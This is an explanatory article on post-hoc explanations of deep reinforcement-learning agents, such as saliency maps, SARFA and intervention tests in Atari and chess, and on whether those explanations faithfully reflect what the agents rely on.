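# Post-hoc explanations of deep reinforcement-learning agents and how far they can be trusted

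## What an explanation of a game-playing agent has to explain

Deep reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make a long series of decisions by trial and error. The agent observes a game or simulation, uses a neural network to choose an action, and receives a reward when things go well. Its choices improve as training goes on. Such agents have beaten professionals at Go and outscored people at many video games. But training produces only a very large set of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why the agent made a particular move.

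People who have to rely on an agent, or repair one, want to know why it acts as it does. Several families of methods now produce explanations after training, such as heat maps over the screen, breakdowns of the reward the agent expects, and descriptions of what would have had to be different for it to act otherwise. Whether these explanations deserve trust depends on what they are supposed to explain, so it helps to begin with how an agent gets from a screen to a move.

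### From screen to action

In the Atari game Pong, two players slide paddles up and down to bat a ball past each other. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play it from the pixels alone. The network receives the last four frames, shrunk to grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, because a single frame would not show which way the ball is moving. It outputs a handful of numbers, one for each action the player could take. The agent takes the action with the highest number, holds it for four frames, and then repeats the process.

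Those numbers are Q-values. Each is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. The policy is the rule, here the network itself, that turns an observation into a choice of action. Distant rewards count for less because a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ*ᵗ* in the total, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

At the start of training the network's weights are random, so its Q-values are worthless. The agent's moves are all random at first, and the random share falls to a tenth over the first million frames. After each move the training program stores what was on the screen, what the agent did, what reward followed and what the screen showed next. In Pong the reward is +1 when the agent scores, −1 when its opponent does, and 0 the rest of the time. The program then draws 32 of these stored moments and, for each, compares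 the network's Q-value with a slightly better-informed estimate, which is the reward that followed plus γ times the highest Q-value for the next screen. It adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference. After many repetitions, the Q-values of the moves that led to a point come to reflect the reward for scoring it.

After 10 million frames of training, Mnih and colleagues' agent won its games of Pong by an average of 20 points out of a possible 21, while an expert human player lost by 3. By 2015, a network of the same type had played 49 Atari games and exceeded human level on 29 of them, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

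Many other agents skip the step of picking the largest Q-value. Their networks give each action a raw score, the logit, and a function known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum. The agent then draws its action at random with those probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ball in Pong is heading for the top of the screen:

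| Action | Logit | Probability | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Stay | 0 | 0.20 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Down | 0 | 0.20 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

The state-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from this situation, before it chooses its next action. It is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action, which here is 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.20 × (−0.1) = 0.6. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) defines an action's advantage as its Q-value minus the state-value, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The advantage measures how much better the action is than the policy's average. If an agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the state-value equals that Q-value, so the chosen action has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative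 advantage, or zero if it ties.

### Harder than explaining a classifier

An explanation of an image classifier identifies which features of a photograph produced a label such as "husky", and a person can check whether the label is right. A move in Pong has no correct label, because its value depends on what happens later. Mnih and colleagues note that feedback on an action may arrive only after thousands of time steps. They also plotted an agent's predicted value over 30 frames of Seaquest, a submarine game. The value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back once the enemy was gone. Much of this change reflected a reward the agent had not yet received. An explanation therefore needs to cover what the agent is playing for as well as what is on the current screen.

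A second difficulty is that a Q-value mixes how good the situation is with how good the action is. If the opponent's paddle jammed and every Q-value in the table rose by 0.5, the state-value would also rise by 0.5. The advantages would not change, and the agent would have the same reason to go up. Yet anyone who explained the move by asking what changes the Q-value of "up" would list the jammed paddle as a major influence.

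*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows this mistake in practice. In one chess position, the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it from the board would make White's position much worse whatever the move. Two earlier methods for making saliency maps (heat maps over the input that mark the parts said to matter most) therefore highlighted White's queen as a reason for the bishop move.

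State-value and advantage can matter at different moments. In the racing game Enduro, Wang and colleagues note, the choice between steering left and right matters only when a collision is near, while the value of the situation matters all the time. They built a network that estimates state-value and advantage in separate streams. They had to constrain the network to keep the two distinct, because adding a constant to the state-value and subtracting it from the advantages leaves the Q-values unchanged. Most agents don't estimate the two separately.

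### Explaining afterwards, or building something readable

A post-hoc explanation of an agent's decision is produced after training, by a method separate from the one that made the decision. The alternative is to train a policy that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a decision tree. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, lists 54 works that train readable policies directly and another 34 that train a readable copy of an opaque policy.

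Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case for readable models. Rudin argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, one could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model computes them. In American arrest data, criminal history and age correlate with race, so a rule that mentions race could reproduce the predictions of a model that never uses race.

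It is easy to overlook the extra help that a readable agent may need. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built Atari agents that work from objects on the screen and relations between them, such as the distance from paddle to ball. The agents choose their actions with a decision tree. On nine games they scored about as well as ordinary deep agents or better, but the experimenters gave them the objects and their positions, whereas the ordinary agents had to find these in the pixels. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), writing about language software in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it.

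### Four questions about an explanation

When people ask whether an explanation is good, they tend to mean one of four things without saying which.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the agent's decision depended on. Nobody can observe this directly. The usual test for agents, which *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls fidelity, is to remove the parts of the input that the explanation marks as critical and see how far the agent's performance falls. This is one proxy for faithfulness among others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, notes that the verdict on faithfulness can vary across tasks and models, and calls validating faithfulness an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model will prove faithful without exception, and would rather grade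 faithfulness by degree than as pass or fail.

They may mean that it is plausible, meaning that it looks right to people. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case, and imagine a judge who mistakes one for the real basis of a prediction about reoffending.

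An explanation may be useful in that it helps people predict or correct the agent. People's own opinions are a poor guide to whether it does. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that researchers often only ask participants how well they understood an explanation. They propose using tasks with right answers instead, such as naming the agent's next action or its goal.

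In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents on Ms. Pacman with different reward schemes (eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, lose a life as fast as possible) and asked 100 people to tell from an explanation which goal an agent was pursuing. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. Participants reached 53.0% with a video of the agent in a similar moment from its training, 34.9% with a summary of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps, 28.7% with a sentence stating its next action, and 22.5% with a saliency map. The last two explain single actions, so they are less suited to a question about goals. Worryingly, participants rated the next-action sentence and the video almost equally for understanding (3.50 and 3.56 on a five-point scale), although their accuracy was nearly twice as high with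 the video.

An explanation's usefulness does not establish its faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical program that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with it because they could tell from the highlights whether the model was right, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model reached its answer.

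Finally, people may mean that what they take from the explanation is true of the world. A chess player who studies why an engine moved its bishop usually wants to learn about chess. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model does not establish this. Testing reliability compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and testing faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither comparison shows whether the model arrives at its results in the way the world does. The explanation can offer a hypothesis, which has to be checked by other means. Oh and Jin are writing about scientific prediction, but the point also applies to agents. A high score shows that a policy wins the game, but not that it wins for the reasons a player would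 want to learn.

### Pong again

Delfosse and colleagues found a case in which the four questions have different answers. Their ordinary deep agents scored highly at Pong, and importance maps suggested sensible reasons for each move. When the experimenters made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it active, the agents could no longer even catch the ball. Pong's code makes the opponent follow the ball constantly, so its paddle is a good clue to where the ball is, and the agents had come to depend on that clue.

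The failure with the paddle hidden is weak evidence on its own, since the network had never been given such a screen and might have failed only because it was unfamiliar. But the readable agents also relied on the opponent's position, as did a small network in a separate experiment in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025). Instead of pixels, that network's input was six numbers giving the positions of the paddles and ball and the ball's velocity.

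The explanation "it moved up because the ball was going up" is plausible but at best partly faithful. It predicts the agent's behaviour well while the opponent is on the screen, but gives no indication of what happens otherwise. It is also sound as a remark about Pong, since players ought to watch the ball. "It moved up because the opponent did" fits the agent better, though few players would find it convincing and it would be bad advice on how to play. It also shows an engineer what to fix. Delfosse and colleagues corrected their readable agents by removing the opponent's position from the relations the agents could use.

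### Atari and StarCraft II

Much of the evidence about explanations comes from Atari games, run through a package called the Arcade Learning Environment. The games have a built-in score, and researchers can replay them in an emulator as often as needed and alter them, as with the hidden paddle. In *Strategic Tasks for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Pocius, Neal and Fern (2019) object that most of these games test low-level control, where an agent makes decisions so frequently that there is little to explain in any one of them. There may be no interesting reason why an agent nudged a paddle at one instant rather than a few frames later.

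They instead used small scenarios in StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game in which players gather resources, raise armies and fight in real time. An agent in the game can face choices that a person would recognise as strategic, such as what to build or where to attack. Such choices are closer to what military planners call a course of action, a candidate plan for carrying out a mission.

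## How saliency maps of agents are made

Each saliency map concerns a single decision. A program takes the screen the agent has just received, scores each part by how much it matters to the network's output, and overlays the scores on the screen as colour. Some programs calculate the scores from the network's weights using calculus. Others change part of the screen, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. The meaning of a bright patch also depends on which output the program measures, which a viewer can't tell from the colours. The patch may have influenced the agent's move, or only its estimate of how well the game is going.

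### Following the gradient

When Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) wrote *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, most saliency maps of agents were maps of gradients. Calculus gives the slope of any of the network's outputs with respect to any pixel. The slope is the rate at which the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. For the Q-value of action *a* and pixel *xᵢ*, the saliency is the size of the slope:

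|∂Q(s, a) / ∂xᵢ|

The table of slopes for every output and every pixel is called the Jacobian, and the maps are named after it. They take little computation to make because backpropagation, the procedure used to train the network, computes all the slopes of one output in a single backward pass.

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) present the slopes as the weights of a straight-line approximation. Close to the current screen, Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where *w* is the list of slopes. The approximation holds only for tiny changes, so the map can miss objects that matter to the Q-value. For example, the Q-value of "up" in Pong might rise with the brightness of the ball until the ball is half bright, and then stay level. On a real screen the ball is fully bright, so the slope is zero and the map leaves the ball dark, although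 deleting the ball would change the Q-value greatly.

Greydanus and colleagues also object that the gradient points towards whatever small change would raise the output fastest, which need not resemble anything that can happen in the game. It might be a faint speckle across the whole screen. They found the resulting maps hard to interpret. Iyer and colleagues had a similar experience with an agent that turned right in Ms. Pacman. Its gradient map highlighted a vague region of the maze but not the objects that mattered.

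A gradient map of a Q-value also mixes state-value with advantage, so a pixel may light up merely because it bears on the state-value.

Grad-CAM, a related method, produces smoother maps by working with the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer holds a stack of coarse grids, each showing where a visual pattern appears on the screen. Grad-CAM averages the slope of the chosen action's logit over each grid, adds the grids together with those averages as weights, and stretches the sum over the screen. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, applied it to an agent that plays BeamRider, a shooting game. The maps highlighted the icons of the agent's three remaining torpedoes even on frames where it chose an action other than firing one, so the highlighted icons do little to explain why it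 chose a particular action.

All of these methods need access to the network's internals, and they need outputs that change smoothly with the input. Puri and colleagues point out that the methods therefore can't be used on a chess engine such as Stockfish, which searches through possible continuations.

### Blurring a patch

Greydanus and colleagues altered the screen image and measured how the agent's outputs changed, instead of computing gradients. Each agent's network had an actor, which outputs a logit for each action and so determines the policy, and a critic, which estimates the state-value.

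To measure how much a point (i, j) matters, the method first makes a blurred copy *A* of the whole frame *I*. It then mixes the copy with the original:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. *M* is a mask that peaks at the chosen point and falls off in a bell curve with a standard deviation of five pixels. The new frame therefore shows the blurred copy around that point and the original elsewhere.

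Blacking out the patch would be simpler, but a black or grey square adds colours and edges that the network may react to. Greydanus and colleagues give the example of a grey square that raises an image classifier's confidence that the image shows an elephant. A blur smears the ball's pixels over a small area, which mostly gives the network less precise information about where the ball is.

The method then runs the network on the altered frame and compares the logits:

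S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

π(I) stands for the list of logits. The formula subtracts one list from the other, squares each difference, adds up the squares and halves the total. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs of the network on their 80-by-80 frames, and then smooth the results into a map. A second map, for the critic, uses ½(V(I) − V(I′))². In their pictures, the actor's map is blue and the critic's is red.

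The method blurs only the latest frame. These agents also had a memory that carried information over from earlier frames, and the blur does not alter this memory. If the memory already contains the ball's course, blurring the ball in one frame may have little effect.

### When every logit falls together

The blur score can be above zero even when blurring leaves the agent's action probabilities unchanged. Suppose an agent playing Pong has logits of 2.0 for "up", 1.0 for "stay" and 0.5 for "down", and blurring a patch changes them to 1.0, 0.0 and −0.5. Each logit has fallen by 1, so the softmax probabilities are the same, but the blur score is ½(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5.

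The agent's behaviour has not changed. Softmax turns the original logits into probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Subtracting 1 from every logit divides each exponential and their sum by *e*, so the probabilities stay the same. The map would still show a bright patch at a place that had no effect on the choice.

Training does not prevent such shifts, because the agent acts on the probabilities, which stay the same when all the logits rise or fall by the same amount. The arithmetic does not show how large the shifts are on real screens. Greydanus and colleagues could have avoided the problem by comparing probabilities. They report in a footnote that logits gave sharper maps, but sharpness makes a map easier to read without making it more faithful.

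If all of an agent's Q-values shift by the same amount, the value of the state has changed, as it would if the opponent's paddle jammed.

### Masking whole objects

People think about Ms. Pacman in terms of ghosts and cherries, and Iyer and colleagues wanted maps in the same terms. They supplied small template pictures of the game's objects, and a program slid each template across the screen to find matches. They then painted over one object at a time in the background colour and compared the Q-value of the chosen action with and without it:

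w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a)

where s₀ is now the screen with the object painted out. The score has a sign, which a blur score lacks. A positive *w* marks an object that raises the reward the agent expects, such as a pellet, and a negative one marks an object that lowers it, such as a ghost. The cost grows with the number of objects, which in these games is small.

The same constant shift also makes this score misleading. If we treat the logits in the Pong example as Q-values and the patch as an object, the Q-value of "up" drops from 2.0 to 1.0. The object therefore scores +1.0, even though the agent's preferences among the actions have not changed.

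Iyer and colleagues tested the maps on 40 people. Participants matched maps to video clips of play 61.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a harder task, they watched a clip that stopped just before a decision and predicted the agent's next move. Half saw object maps of the last three frames, and the other half saw ordinary screenshots. The group with maps scored 58.0% and the group with screenshots scored 56.5%, which was not a significant difference.

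Scores varied somewhat between the ten clips. In one, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Of the people with screenshots, 75% predicted left, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry. Of those with maps, 60% correctly predicted down. In another clip, people with screenshots did better. The comparison put the maps at a disadvantage because they replaced the screenshots and left out the walls of the maze. Iyer and colleagues also suspect that participants had too little training in reading the maps.

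### Keeping only what is specific to the move

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to deal with both the constant shift and features that affect how the agent rates some other action. In the chess position where Stockfish moves its bishop, removing one black pawn would make a different bishop move more attractive. The earlier blur score registers that change, even though the pawn has nothing to do with why the chosen move works.

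SARFA removes or blurs a feature, which turns situation *s* into *s*′, and works from the Q-values before and after. It begins by passing the Q-values through softmax, to give the chosen action *â* a share between 0 and 1:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Puri and colleagues use "specificity" for the drop in that share, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). A shift common to all actions does not affect it.

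For relevance, SARFA sets the chosen action aside and computes the shares of the remaining actions among themselves, before and after the change. It compares the two sets with the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, which is zero when they are identical. It then converts *D* into a similarity:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

*K* is 1 if the other actions kept their relative standing, and it shrinks towards 0 as they are reshuffled. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is close to zero whenever either of them is:

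S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

For the constant shift, Δp = 0 and D = 0, so K = 1 and S = 0, and SARFA leaves the patch dark. The table adds two more invented patches to the same Pong example, again treating the three numbers as Q-values for methods that require them.

| Patch | Scores for up, stay, down after the change | Share of "up" | Blur score | Drop in Q for "up" | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.63 | – | – | – |
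| A: lowers everything | 1.0, 0.0, −0.5 | 0.63 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B: lowers "up" only | 1.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.39 |
| C: raises "stay" only | 2.0, 2.5, 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.42 |

Patch B supports the move up, since without it the agent would be just as likely to stay. Yet the blur score is three times as high for patch A, which supports no action. Masking cannot distinguish the two patches, but SARFA clearly does.

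SARFA handles patch C less well. Like the black pawn, the patch leaves the Q-value of "up" alone and makes "stay" more attractive, so *K* should suppress its score. But *D* is only 0.17 and *K* is 0.86, which lowers the score from 0.44 to 0.42, still above patch B. Even if the value of "stay" rose without limit, *K* would not fall below 0.68, because "stay" already had most of the probability not given to "up". A chess position has dozens of legal moves, and a move that starts with a tiny share of the probability can push *D* much higher. The relevance term *K* can therefore lower the score more in chess than in a game with three moves.

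Anyone computing SARFA should take *K* from Puri and colleagues' own paper. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) gives *K* as the divergence D instead of 1/(1 + D), probably through a slip in the write-up. With that formula, patch B scores zero even though it affects only the chosen action, and the score for patch A is undefined because it requires dividing zero by zero.

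Puri and colleagues list several limits that remain even with the right formula. SARFA works by removing features, so it cannot show that an empty square matters, as it often does in chess. Some removals produce positions that the rules forbid, such as a board without a king, which the program has to skip. SARFA also tests only one feature at a time. If two knights both guard a square, removing either one changes nothing, so the map may highlight neither, even though the move depends on having at least one of them.

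Another limit is that SARFA uses softmax to turn Q-values into shares. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value never computes these shares, and the differences between them depend on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten would change such an agent's saliency map but not its best moves.

### Planted hints

Nobody knows in advance what a trained agent depends on, so Greydanus and colleagues built agents for which they could predict this. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of frames from three Atari games. The brightness of these pixels encoded the move that an expert agent was most likely to make. They trained one set of agents to copy the expert's moves from these frames. A control set learned from frames with random hint pixels, so those agents had to use the game itself. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above the human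 baseline, and the experimenters could not tell the two sets apart by watching them play.

The blur maps showed a clear difference in all three games, with bright patches over the hint pixels for the agents that had learned from real hints.

Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. The students judged which agent had the more robust strategy, first from plain video and then from the same video with saliency maps. The number who picked the control agent rose from 11 to 18, and the number who picked the hint-reading agent fell from 15 to 8. Five could not tell in each round. With the maps, 21 students also named the hint pixels as the hint-reading agent's main source of information.

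The improvement is large for such a small group, but every student saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched the plain videos twice. Some of the gain might have come from watching a second time, though in their written answers the students generally said they changed their minds because of the agent's attention to "the green dots".

A planted feature tests a saliency method against a known answer. A method that failed to highlight the hint pixels would have been useless, and the blur method did highlight them. But the test was easy because the hints stood still, apart from everything else, and each one was enough to determine the move. In real play the useful clues move and overlap, as the opponent's paddle and the ball do in Pong, and an agent may be able to do without any one of them.

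The experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms. On some frames the hint-reader's map highlighted the ball as well as the hint pixels. The agent may have used both, or the map may have highlighted the ball wrongly, and the experimenters had no independent way to find out. The experiment does not test the constant shift either. A hint pixel favours one action over the others, so it moves the logits apart, and in that case the blur score and the agent's choice agree. Because these agents learned by copying moves rather than from rewards, they are also a poor test of whether a map confuses a good action with a good situation.

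### Stories about Pong and Breakout

Greydanus and colleagues also used their maps on agents trained in the ordinary way, where they had no known answer to check the maps against. They made saliency videos of three episodes of 2,000 frames and noted what stood out.

Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent low and then aimed high, but the saliency maps suggested otherwise. The maps highlighted little except the agent's own paddle as the ball approached, and only the ball after the shot. The researchers concluded that the agent was "exploiting the deterministic nature of the Pong environment" and had overfit to that particular opponent.

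That may be right, but the map is thin evidence for it. The blur touched one frame and left the agent's memory of the earlier ones intact, so one would also expect a dark ball if the agent had followed the ball closely until then. Greydanus and colleagues tried a version of their test on the memory, shrinking it by 1%. Memory mattered most just before the ball reached the paddle, though they warn that the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

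Weitkamp and colleagues gave a similar explanation of their own Pong agent, based on Grad-CAM maps. That agent scored 21 points in each of 100 games, and after the opening it played every round the same way, hitting one high shot and then retreating to the lower corner. This repetition is better evidence for a memorised trick than either set of maps, and it is visible in the video without a saliency map.

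In Breakout, good agents dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so the ball bounces around behind the bricks. Greydanus and colleagues claimed that their agent switches a "tunneling mode" on and off within a single frame. They based this on the critic's saliency map, where the far left of the wall was dark, then lit up 20 frames later and stayed lit for 70 frames. But the critic estimates reward and does not choose moves, so the change could mean that the agent had begun to dig on purpose, or only that the network had begun to predict the points.

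An experimenter could test both claims by altering the game, for instance by giving the Pong agent a different opponent or moving the half-built tunnel. Greydanus and colleagues did neither, and their claims remained hypotheses.

The researchers made better use of the maps with agents that played badly. In Ms. Pacman, the maps of several half-trained agents highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agent received no penalty for being caught by a ghost. That fact about the rewards is true whether or not the maps were faithful.

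### Chess players and chess experts

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA mainly on chess, using the engine Stockfish, which at the time combined search with hand-written rules for judging positions. They gave 40 club-level players 15 puzzles, with or without a map of the pieces that mattered to Stockfish's move.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
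| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' score | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues' score | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The players solved more puzzles with SARFA, and solved them faster, but the two older scores seriously hurt their performance. Puri and colleagues noticed that maps from the blur paper's score often confused players by highlighting pieces that had no part in the tactic. They write that Iyer and colleagues' maps were marginally better than none, but this is inconsistent with their own figures.

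A puzzle has one correct move and Stockfish finds it, so a saliency map here acts as a hint to the solution. A good hint directs a player to the pieces that make the move work, but we can't tell from a puzzle score whether those pieces led Stockfish to choose that move.

For a test without players, Puri and colleagues asked three experts to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles and kept the pieces that a majority agreed on. They then measured how well each method ranked those pieces above the rest. SARFA scored 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and beat both older methods and each of its own two components used alone. When they removed a random unimportant piece from each position, SARFA's score stayed at 0.92.

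Agreement with experts measures a saliency map's plausibility. The experts marked what makes the move good according to human understanding of chess, without examining Stockfish. Huber, Limmer and André also object that the test compares the map with human reasoning rather than the agent's.

In chess, the pieces experts mark as important may be close to the ones the agent relies on, because a sound tactic fails if a key piece is missing, and a strong engine has to respond to that. This match isn't assured for other agents. Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agents, for example, had come to depend on the opponent's paddle. Experts asked to mark what matters on that screen would probably choose the ball, so scoring maps against their choices would penalise a map that exposed the agents' weakness.

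### Adding maps to summaries of play

Viewers learn little about how an agent behaves in general from an explanation of one decision. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) therefore combined saliency maps with short video summaries of play and tested what each contributed.

In one study, three agents learned to play Ms. Pacman. One learned from the normal score, one received rewards only for eating power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. The 133 participants, recruited online, each saw one of four kinds of summary. Half watched clips drawn at random from the agent's play, and the rest watched clips picked by an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It picks moments where the agent's best action has a much higher Q-value than its second best, and it avoids near-duplicates. Within each half, some participants saw the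 clips with a green saliency map and others saw them without one.

The researchers made their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the Q-value of the chosen action and works backwards through the network to the pixels. At each layer, it divides that value among the neurons according to how much each contributed. It does not blur the screen or use gradients. In most of the convolutional layers, the researchers' version passes the whole amount to the single largest contributor, which keeps the maps sparse. They reported that the maps did not discriminate well between actions, so the study did not test a method like SARFA.

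Participants tried to name the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy in their own words, and chose which of two agents they would want to play for them. In the version they published the next year, Huber and colleagues report that well-chosen clips helped significantly. People who saw them identified the important objects better and were more satisfied, and with plain video they also picked the better agent more often.

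The saliency maps made no significant difference to any of these, though there were hints of a benefit. People who saw well-chosen clips with maps tended to describe the strategies best, and among those who saw random clips, the maps seemed to help people choose the better agent. Huber and colleagues think the maps helped people notice that the agent relied heavily on Pac-Man's own position, which those without maps rarely mentioned.

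Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers. One wrote that the green highlighting was not "useful or relevant". Another could not decide whether an agent that "looked" around the board was better or worse than one that concentrated on a small area. Recognising the highlighted object is enough when the map is of a photograph, but the viewer of an agent's map also has to work out what that object leads the agent to do, perhaps many moves later, which the map does not show.

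A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), replaced the maps with a breakdown of the rewards the agent expected from each action. This time the explanations of individual decisions contributed substantially to people's understanding, and the choice of clips mattered less than before.

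## Testing saliency claims by changing the game

Greydanus and colleagues concluded from a saliency map that their Breakout agent had a "tunneling mode", but they never moved the tunnel to check. Atrey, Clary and Jensen found in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) that such untested claims were the norm. They surveyed the explanations researchers had drawn from saliency maps of agents, then tested three typical ones by altering the games.

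### Forty-six claims

The survey began with 90 papers that cited the original work on gradient, blur, object or attention maps. Attention maps come from networks with a built-in mechanism for weighting parts of the screen. Eleven of the 90 papers used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and together they made 46 claims.

| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with a further experiment |
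|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blur | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| All | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Every claim is based on the assumption that the bright areas are what the agent is focusing on. Forty also include an explanation of what the agent does. One is that an agent playing the racing game Enduro recognises dawn from the colours of the sky and mountains, and gets ready for the next race. Only three claims (7%) came with any further experiment.

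The percentage depends heavily on a few papers. In Atrey and colleagues' full list of claims, 17 come from a single paper by Yang and colleagues (2018) and another eight from Greydanus and colleagues. The three tested claims come from two papers, so two of the eleven papers ran a test, which is still few.

Annasamy and Sycara (2019) suspected from their saliency maps that a Ms. Pacman agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet beside a route it had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it. Their Space Invaders agent liked to shoot from the left end of the screen. When they turned the triangle of alien ships upside down, it kept shooting from there and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues (2018) thought their Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They let it play several games, and it mostly died of suffocation.

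### A diver "misunderstood as an enemy"

Some of the 46 claims would be hard to test. In Seaquest, the player's submarine shoots at enemies and rescues divers. Because a diver was bright in the saliency map, Zahavy and colleagues (2016) wrote that their agent had noticed the diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues object that nobody can say what observation would disprove this.

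It is easy to check whether the diver is bright in the saliency map and whether the agent fires. It is harder to check whether the agent has "misunderstood" the diver. An agent that takes divers for enemies would fire at them, but so would an agent that fires at anything in front of it, or one that fires constantly because firing carries no penalty. An experimenter could test a narrower claim, such as that the agent fires at a diver as often as at an enemy in the same place, by swapping one for the other and counting the shots, though no count would settle whether the agent had misunderstood anything.

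Atrey and colleagues trace such claims to two assumptions. Researchers assume that a bright region corresponds to something the network represents, such as a ball or a tunnel, and that the relations among bright regions correspond to a behaviour, such as aiming. These assumptions come naturally because people learn games by sorting things into kinds and working out what causes what, but a network may divide up the screen quite differently.

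To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

In the Breakout example, the bricks are salient, which implies that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. If this explanation is right, moving the tunnel should shift both the salient region and the agent's aim to the new location.

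### Changing pixels and changing the game

Atrey and colleagues sort the changes an experimenter can make by what they affect.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Teleporting the player |

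The game state is the game's record of where everything is and how it is moving. "Fat-hand" is a term from research on causation for an intervention that disturbs more than the experimenter intended. Whether a change is fat-hand or semantics-preserving depends on the concept. For example, mirroring a Breakout wall preserves the concept "tunnel" but not "tunnel on the left".

Blurring the ball alters the screen after the game has drawn it from its internal state and before the network receives it. The result is a smear that the game would not draw for any position of the ball. The network learned only from screens the game can draw, so its output on a blurred one may have little to do with how it plays. The blur also leaves the ball where it was in the game, so it reveals nothing about what the agent would do if the ball were elsewhere.

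In a game-state intervention, the experimenter changes the game's internal state, for example by moving the ball, and the game redraws the screen. The new screen is consistent and play can continue, so the experimenter can count points and deaths as well as compare saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues did this with ToyBox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets the experimenter set any part of the state.

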